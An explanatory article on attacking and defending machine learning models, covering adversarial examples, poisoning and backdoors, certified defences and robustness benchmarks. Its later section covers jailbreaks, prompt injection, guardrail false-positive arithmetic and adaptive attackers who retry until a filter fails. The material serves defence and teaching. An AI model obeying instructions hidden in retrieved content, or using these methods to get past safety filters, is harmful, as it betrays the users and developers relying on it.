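# Defending machine learning models against attack: why the work is specialised, why in-house teams struggle, and when to buy a product

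## What can an attacker do to a machine learning model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples are a spam filter fitted to past emails, an image classifier, and the language model behind a chatbot. Adversarial attacks exploit this dependence on data. A stolen password or a server break-in also endangers a model, but in the same way as any other software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction and leaves such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity.

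### How a model learns and runs

A model has parameters, which are numbers that determine its output for each input. Training adjusts the parameters using example data. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on those examples, and the gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Inference means using the trained model on new inputs, with the parameters fixed.

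Many of the attacks below concern classifiers, models that output one of a fixed set of labels. A simple classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold. A spam filter, for example, might label an email as spam if its score is above zero.

One can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient shows how to change each pixel or word count to raise the loss fastest. An attacker who changes the input in that direction can produce one that the model gets wrong. Many of the classic attacks are variations on this step.

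### Four aims, and two newer attacks

| Aim | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inference | Control over an input | A wrong output for that input |
| Poisoning | Training | Control over some training data, or over the model itself | A model that misbehaves, in general or on chosen inputs |
| Model extraction | Inference | The ability to query the model | A copy of its behaviour or its parameters |
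| Extraction of private training data | Inference | The ability to query the model | Facts about the records behind the model |

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. A slightly and deliberately altered input that the model misclassifies is called an adversarial example. Poisoning can be crude, as when an attacker makes a spam filter so unreliable that people switch it off, or narrow, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a chosen trigger sets off. A backdoor attacker usually has to tamper with the training data first and later add the trigger to an input.

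The mildest form of the fourth aim is membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Even this can do harm. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, it reveals that a person has the disease. Attackers often extract a model to prepare for evasion, since they can study a good copy at leisure and find inputs likely to fool the original.

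Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the property each one violates. Evasion violates integrity, poisoning violates integrity or availability, and both kinds of extraction violate privacy. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add a fourth category, "misuse enablement", for attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. Jailbreaks work much like evasion attacks. The attacker changes the input while the model's parameters stay fixed, and some jailbreaks are found with the same kind of gradient search. But an evasion attacker wants the model to make a mistake, while a jailbreak attacker wants a capable answer that the developer meant to withhold.

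In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email. The victim is usually the user, whose mail assistant might, for example, forward private messages to a stranger. NIST calls this "indirect prompt injection", because its broader term "prompt injection" also covers users who override a developer's instructions themselves. Attackers can use prompt injection for almost any aim, and NIST's taxonomy lists it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data together, as a single run of text.

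### Threat models and access

Nobody can say whether a model is secure without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history and survey of the field, divides the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Attackers differ most in their knowledge of the model and their access to it. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's internals, including its parameters, knows about any defence in place, and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access lies in between. Defenders assume white-box access to find the worst case, even though it may seem unrealistic.

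Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that attackers always know something about their target. Anyone who queries an animal classifier, for example, knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. An attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods and then try the same attacks on the target. Attacks that work on the substitute often work on the target too, a property known as transfer. Attackers can also search for attacks by querying the target directly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

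An experiment on malware in PDF files illustrates a threat model. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that judged a file by how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. The attacker's goal was to get a malicious file past the classifier. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit of 50. The researchers set each classifier to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files and varied what the attacker knew.

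An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could almost always get a file past a linear one, which adds up weighted inputs, by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Evasion was only slightly less likely when the attacker knew just the keywords and the type of classifier, and trained a substitute on 100 files that the target had labelled. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their score was nearly flat far from the decision threshold and the attacker's search had almost no gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the search could progress and the networks failed far more often.

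### From spam filters to neural networks

The field grew out of spam filtering. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining methods assumed the data would not change in response to the mining. Spammers do change their messages to get past filters, so the paper treated filtering as a game between the classifier and an adversary. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon studied how a few well-chosen edits could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images. Filter makers responded with text recognition, and spammers then added noise to the images. Researchers described poisoning attacks in 2006 against systems that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam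 filters.

In 2013, two groups independently began using gradients to craft attacks. Biggio and colleagues did so in the PDF experiment. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked deep image classifiers, which were then setting records, and coined the term "adversarial example". They changed photographs in ways a person could hardly see, and a leading network then labelled every one an ostrich. They report that this kind of attack worked on every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Interest grew rapidly, and NIST's taxonomy counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

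### Why test accuracy does not measure the worst case

The result was odd because these networks were accurate. But test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that the developers held back from training, which come from the same source as the training data. It is an average over inputs that occur without an attacker's interference. A defender needs to know whether the model gets any input wrong within the range of changes that an attacker can make, because the attacker will search for such an input and needs only one.

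Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of deliberate changes and random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One small neural network classified every training image correctly and misclassified 1.54% of test images. On a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, deliberate changes with an average size of about 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as strong made the digits barely readable to a person, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Testing with random noise would have almost entirely missed this weakness.

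Accuracy on clean data is also a poor guide to which models best resist attack. In the same experiments, a heavily constrained linear classifier with a 20% test error took changes of 0.14 to defeat completely, more than double what the accurate network took. Changes of 0.062 were enough to defeat another linear classifier, which had 7.4% error. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength and choosing between models on the whole curve, because the most accurate model on clean data may be the first to fail under attack.

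### A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

How can changes too small to see reverse a decision? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, so n = 10,000, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let a positive score mean "malicious". Suppose a malicious image scores +0.3, so the classifier flags it correctly.

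The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by about 0.39. The new score is −0.09, so the classifier passes the image as harmless.

If the attacker had picked each direction by coin toss, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.004, a hundredth as much. In general, if the weights have average size m and each of the n inputs moves by ε, the coordinated shift is ε × m × n. For a fixed ε, this shift grows in proportion to n, while random shifts grow only with the square root of n.

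The same thing happens with real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they changed each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 in a coordinated way, which left the digits legible to a person, the model misclassified 99%.

They argue that neural networks fail for the same reason, because designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train. To support this, they computed the gradient once, moved every pixel a fixed amount in the harmful direction, and got a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This shows that many inputs and near-linear behaviour are enough to produce adversarial examples, but it is less clear that they fully explain them. In their 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*,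 Rando, Zhang and colleagues write that the field has struggled even to understand fully why these weaknesses exist.

### Why these flaws resist patching

A programmer fixes an ordinary software bug by finding the faulty line, correcting it and adding a test, usually without affecting the rest of the program. The linear classifier above has no faulty line to correct. It uses the weights that training produced and computes the sum correctly, but the sum has 10,000 terms, and adding up that many creates the weakness.

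Blocking the offending image doesn't stop the attacker either, because many other images would work. The attacker needs to change only 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels in the right direction. The number of ways to choose those 8,000 has more than 2,000 digits, and each choice gives a different image that works. Retraining the model changes its weights, but the attacker can then read or estimate the new ones.

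Attacks made for an old model may even work on a newly trained one. Szegedy and colleagues took adversarial examples made for one of their linear classifiers and fed them to a neural network that had not been used to make them. The network misclassified 48.1% of them, compared with 5% of images with random noise about twice as strong. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on separate data. The weakness seems to come more from the task and the method of learning than from any single model, so a defence has to change how the model behaves across a region of inputs. This commonly makes the model somewhat less accurate on harmless inputs.

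Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on conventional software in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both through the same channel.

Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences are used because they appear to work. According to Rando and colleagues, even the narrow problem of defending against tiny changes to an image's pixels remained largely unsolved after a decade of research, although researchers agree on what counts as success. With language models, the attacker may type anything, and whether an output is "harmful" is partly a matter of judgement,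 so a developer may have no precise definition of what it would mean to fix a jailbreak.

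## How is a classifier made to withstand altered inputs?

The most widely studied defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Developers can also leave the classifier as it is and try to clean its inputs or reject suspicious ones.

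Research on these defences usually starts by defining which changes the attacker may make. For images, this is usually a limit on the size of the change. Let x be the original image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with three numbers per pixel if it is in colour. Let δ be the attacker's change, so that the classifier receives x + δ. The L∞ size of δ is the largest change to any single number. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit file.

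### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the average but put an attacker inside it:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, f_θ(x + δ) for the model's output on the altered image, L for the loss and ε for the size limit. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change within the limit. The developer has to solve the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If a developer could bring the expression close to zero, no allowed change would fool the model on that data.

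Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. One training step goes roughly like this:

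1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each, within the limit of 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every number in the image by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has made ten moves.
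5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, using the original, correct labels.

It was not obvious that this would work, because a gradient search can get stuck on a local peak and miss a more harmful change elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different peaks, but the loss at each was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that an isolated point with much higher loss could still exist, but gradient methods would rarely find it.

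They also found that small networks could not learn the task. A boundary that must stay outside a box around each training image is more complex than one that only separates the images, so a network needs many more parameters to represent it.

The search accounts for most of the extra computation. A forward pass runs the model once to get its output. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, an ordinary training step, which also computes gradients, takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Ten search moves take about as much as 20, and a loss called TRADES, which balances performance on original and attacked images, adds seven. The total is 27, or nine times as much as an ordinary step.

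### Why developers can't reuse a fixed stock of attacks

The worst change to an image depends on the model's current parameters, which change with every training step. The altered images therefore have to be regenerated throughout training, which takes much more computation than attacking the model once and adding the saved images to the training data.

Training on a stock of saved attacks can leave a classifier just as open to new ones. In the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, an attacker who moved every pixel by ε = 1/255 could shift the score by 0.39, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. Saved attacks push the pixels up and down in a fixed pattern, so training can resist them just by adjusting the weights until the effects of that pattern cancel out. The sum of the weights' sizes can stay as large as before, and then an attacker who reads the new weights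 can again shift the score by 0.39. If the developer recomputes the attack at every training step, there is no fixed pattern to cancel, so training has to make the possible shift small compared with the scores.

Training against a weak search can fail in a similar way. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared training against one-step and ten-step searches on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. At the smallest limit on the attacker's changes, robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, was 22.7% with one-step training and 23.8% with ten-step training. At the largest limit, it was 0% with one-step training and 4.1% with ten-step training. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to beat the one-step attack in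 particular and has no resistance to a longer search.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a classifier will withstand every attack on a particular image, because a better search might succeed where an earlier one failed. A certified defence gives that guarantee for a stated class of changes, and randomised smoothing was the first to do so for large image classifiers. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that its assumptions allow.

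The method works with any base classifier. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, classify the noisy copy, repeat this many times and return the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy this label. If there are only two classes, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every image within an L2 distance of

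R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average. With more than two classes, the formula also uses p_B, the probability of the second most likely class, and becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The proof uses the fact that the attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier with a given p_A would lose the most votes. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If p_A is 0.9, this boundary lies 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, so the original label keeps its majority until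 the change reaches that size. Every other base classifier with the same p_A withstands changes at least as large.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a change of size 0.64 is spread evenly over all of them, each number moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017. That is 0.42 of a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. The guarantee also covers some more concentrated changes, such as moving 100 of the numbers by 16 levels each. But moving every number by four levels, which is still hard to see, produces an L2 size of about 6.1, more than nine times the guaranteed radius.

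Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no alteration within the stated radius will change the classification.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Guaranteed L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
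| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered images falls as well.

Smoothing also requires more computation for each prediction. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with a high probability that the defender chooses. If σ is 0.5 and all of 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the radius rises to only about 1.6, so labelling a hundred times as many copies roughly doubles the radius for that image.

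The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which normally means training a new classifier. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes a practical alternative, denoised smoothing, in which a separate model removes the noise from each copy before the existing classifier labels it. The guarantee still covers only L2 changes. Researchers have worked on extending smoothing to regions of other shapes, according to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

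### Other certified defences

Some verification methods examine the network directly. Exact methods determine whether any allowed change would alter the label, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Conservative methods calculate outer limits on each layer's output. They can handle larger networks, but may fail to certify an image that is safe.

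RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes one such model for CIFAR-10. A proof shows that the model classifies 32.24% of the test images correctly under any L∞ change of up to 8/255. The leaderboard's attacks left 32.64% correctly classified, so the proof covers nearly all the images on which the model could be robust. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is too low for all but a few applications.

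Another option is to build a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does. If the top label's score is far enough above the others, no small change to the input can alter the prediction. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that more training data improves these networks, but that the gains eventually diminish unless the network also grows.

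### Cleaning and screening inputs

Input cleaning processes each input before it reaches the classifier, for example by reducing the number of colour levels in an image, compressing it again or having a generative model redraw it. A detector instead tries to recognise altered inputs, so that the system can refuse them or send them to a person. Both are attractive to a team with a working model, because neither requires retraining it.

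Cleaning relies on the attacker's change being more fragile than the content of the image. This is often true when the attacker did not plan for the cleaning step, since rounding the colours may erase the change. An attacker who knows about the step can treat the cleaner and the classifier as a single model and search for a change that survives cleaning and still fools the classifier. Cleaning can also remove detail that the classifier needs.

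Detection relies on altered inputs being measurably different from natural ones. They might have unusual pixel statistics, for example, or get a different label after slight blurring. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can search for a change that fools the classifier while keeping that measurement in the normal range. Detectors also flag some harmless inputs. With a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless images a day would reject 10,000 of them.

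These defences are also easy to overrate. Rounding, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a simple gradient attack makes no progress even if there are changes that would fool the classifier. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that defences often just make gradient attacks harder if they lack usable gradients, involve randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. They generally exclude such defences, except those with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing. This rules out many cleaning methods, so their published results are hard to compare with those of adversarially trained models. Cleaning may still be an easy way to stop people who reuse published attacks, but a team should not rely on it against someone who studies its system.

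### Where robustness stands on RobustBench

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. Its L∞ limit lets an attack change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Test and model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: top model (WideResNet-94-16) | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
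| CIFAR-10: smaller model (WideResNet-82-8) | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10: Mądry and colleagues' model | about 46 million | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10: undefended model | 36 million | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet: top model (Swin-L) | about 197 million | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet: undefended model (ResNet-50) | about 26 million | 76.52% | 0% |

Adversarial training works, since the undefended models get nothing right under attack. But the top model's 73.71% accuracy under attack is still too low to make it secure. If an attacker can try ten random images from the CIFAR-10 test set and needs only one to be misclassified, the model has about a 5% chance (0.7371 to the tenth power) of withstanding all ten attempts. However, the leaderboard assumes white-box access, and attackers without it do worse. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks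 in their own tests, and 64% against attacks transferred from other models.

Small differences at the top of the table mean little. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already robust network. An attack that used a smooth approximation of this operation cut the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second.

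Progress has slowed. The best CIFAR-10 result rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, but in July 2026 Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, still took 17 of its test models from the February 2025 ImageNet ranking. Progress may have slowed partly because researchers have moved on to language models, a shift that Rando and colleagues describe. The leaderboard may therefore understate what a well-funded laboratory could achieve today, but it remains the best public record.

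### What more compute would buy

For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. On that curve, robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise it from 60% to about 61.4%. The electricity bill grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.95, so it would be about nine times as large. The accuracy curve fitted the results only loosely, and none of the models trained on more than a million synthetic images.

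Bartoldson and colleagues gained more from scaling by using far more data, generating up to 300 million synthetic images. They studied how robustness depends on model size and the amount and quality of data. They found that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A model with 79 million parameters beat it by about one percentage point with the same compute. Their biggest training run produced the model that now leads the CIFAR-10 table, about three points above the old record.

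Even so, they predict that robust accuracy on this test will level off near 90%, however much compute and perfect data a developer uses. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could be badly off, but even chips a hundred times faster would need 30 years. It seems safe to conclude that larger runs of the same method won't solve the problem at an affordable price.

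The 90% ceiling may be partly a flaw in the test. Three members of the research team reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model and judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%. On the valid images alone, the model scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, so a gap of about 17 points remains, though three raters from the same team are weak evidence for an exact figure.

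### What a team would pay

How much accuracy a team gives up by using a robust model depends on what it would otherwise use. With no attacker present, the top robust model gets about one CIFAR-10 image in 16 wrong, while the best undefended models are 99.5% accurate and get one in 200 wrong. The loss looks smaller against RobustBench's undefended model, which is 94.78% accurate, only about one point better than the top robust model.

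Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. The ImageNet models were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model, and 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models with the same or nearly the same design. On CIFAR-10 the gaps were 12.0 and 7.6 points. The comparison by design better measures how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. It is more reliable for ImageNet, because many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons had to use an undefended model with only a similar design.

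The loss may arise because an ordinary model gains accuracy by adding up weak evidence about the correct label from many pixels. An attacker can reverse that evidence with tiny changes, so a robust model has to rely on it less. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites both a theoretical argument that the trade-off is inherent and later work arguing that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, so at least some of the earlier loss came from poorer methods. A team can also combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one, although it then has to run two networks. One such pair on RobustBench reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

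Training time is easier to predict. With nine times the computation per step, a one-day training run takes nine days on the same hardware, and longer if the team enlarges the model or generates extra data. Faster training methods can lose much of the benefit. Among ImageNet models with the ResNet-50 design, one trained with a fast method has 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for a more conventionally trained one. RobustBench offers many of its models for download, so a team doesn't have to start from scratch. However, the team would probably still have to run the attack search while fine-tuning the model to recognise its own categories robustly.

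Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of changes it was trained on. Croce and colleagues tested three robust CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy simulated fog. The models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% of the images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an undefended model. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of natural distortion, but a team that expects fog would be worse off with these models than with an undefended one.

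Other deliberate changes can also cause errors. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L∞ ranking and also tested them with L2 and L1 changes, which exposed failures that the usual L∞ score does not show. L1 measures the total change across all pixels, so an L1 attacker can alter a few pixels heavily. Singh, Croce and Hein made their ImageNet models more resistant to L1 and L2 changes by replacing the first layer, which cut the image into patches, with a small stack of convolutional layers. They had trained the models only against L∞ changes.

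Outside image recognition, a size limit may not describe what an attacker can do. In the experiment on malicious PDF files, the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. A team defending such a classifier can still use Mądry and colleagues' formula, with that rule in place of ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. But it has to write the rule itself, build a search for altered inputs that satisfy it and run its own tests, because RobustBench's figures don't measure how well its classifier would withstand these attacks.

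## How are language-model applications protected from hostile instructions?

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a language model and displays the output or acts on it. In an agent, the model can also call tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. The attacker may be the user, who attempts a jailbreak, or an outsider, who plants a prompt injection in an email or web page. Both can write whatever they like, with no equivalent of the 8/255 limit that image researchers set on pixel changes. Developers therefore combine partial defences: prompt wording, safety training, guardrails, classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and designs that limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

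### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers label their own instructions, the user's request and any retrieved web page by role, and train the model to give some roles priority. The labels are also tokens in the text, so they influence the model's predictions but do not enforce that priority.

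David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its privileges.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent these roles. They wrapped identical web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. They then tested the classifiers on a correctly labelled conversation about gardening, where passages in the style of the model's own reasoning received a score of 85% for "reasoning". The score was still 85% when the researchers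 labelled the whole conversation as user text, so style had overridden the label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Neither prompt wording nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the model by rotating the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that represent data tokens. The same word then has a different embedding depending on whether it appears in instructions or data. This improved separation without repeating the model's initial training, but a developer must still be able to modify the model and train it further.

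### Prompt wording and safety training

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. A developer can warn the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material, repeat the user's request after that material, or mark the material as data, a technique called spotlighting. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) compared all three on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools, such as email and a calendar. Some of the tool outputs contain hostile instructions. With GPT-4.1 and no defence, 62.5% of attacks achieved the attacker's goal. Spotlighting reduced this to 53.7%, repeating the request to 48.1% and the warning to 41.7%. With these defences, the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as it did without them.

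The benefit of spotlighting varies widely. *APEX* (2026) used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that spotlighting cut attack success from 17.0% to 0.2% on AgentDojo, but only from 59.8% to 51.1% on a second benchmark, where malicious tools sit alongside legitimate ones. A team therefore has to test its own wording with its own model and tools.

In safety training, developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions in untrusted text. This works quite well against familiar attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injected commands in web pages, the commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every OpenAI model they tested except one, where the rate was 26%. The researchers argue that training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks, which would explain why new ones get through.

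Safety training does worse against difficult jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with safety training alone, blocked only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The researchers had already discarded attempts that failed against a model without safety training, so everyday attempts would probably succeed less often.

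### Guardrails and the arithmetic of a filter

A guardrail checks inputs or outputs separately from the main model. It can be a list of banned phrases, a small classifier or a second language model. Several companies sell guardrails as products. Most guardrails score each text and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

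Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are hostile. Its guardrail detects 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. The guardrail therefore flags 900 attacks, misses 100, and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged requests are attacks, and the application turns away about 11 harmless requests for every attack it blocks.

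Better detection would hardly help. Even if the guardrail caught every attack, only 9% of its flags would be real attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false flags, and 64% of all flags would then be real attacks. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate largely determines whether a team can realistically act on the guardrail's flags.

### Why retries matter

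The 90% detection rate applies to a single try. If the filter catches each try independently at that rate, an attacker who makes 20 tries has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one through. With 99% detection, the chance is about 18% after 20 tries and 50% after 69.

Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Resending the same text doesn't help if the filter always gives it the same score. Suppose a filter always catches nine attack methods out of ten and never catches the tenth. Its average detection rate is 90%, but an attacker who knows only one method has the same 10% chance of success after twenty tries as after one.

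An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the simple calculation suggests. Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past most of twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, modelled an automated attacker that uses another model to judge which attempts look promising. They showed that if a defence simply blocks what it detects, the attacker's success rate can approach 100% as the number of queries grows, provided the chance of finding a promising attempt does not fall towards zero as the search continues. This holds even when the attempts depend on one another. They suggest answering detected attacks with harmless text that an automated judge would mistake for success.

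A service can also limit retries by slowing or banning suspicious accounts. This is less effective against prompt injection, because an attacker can plant the same text on many pages and wait for many people's agents to read it. In either case, an instruction that gets past the filter may still fail, because the model can refuse or ignore it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

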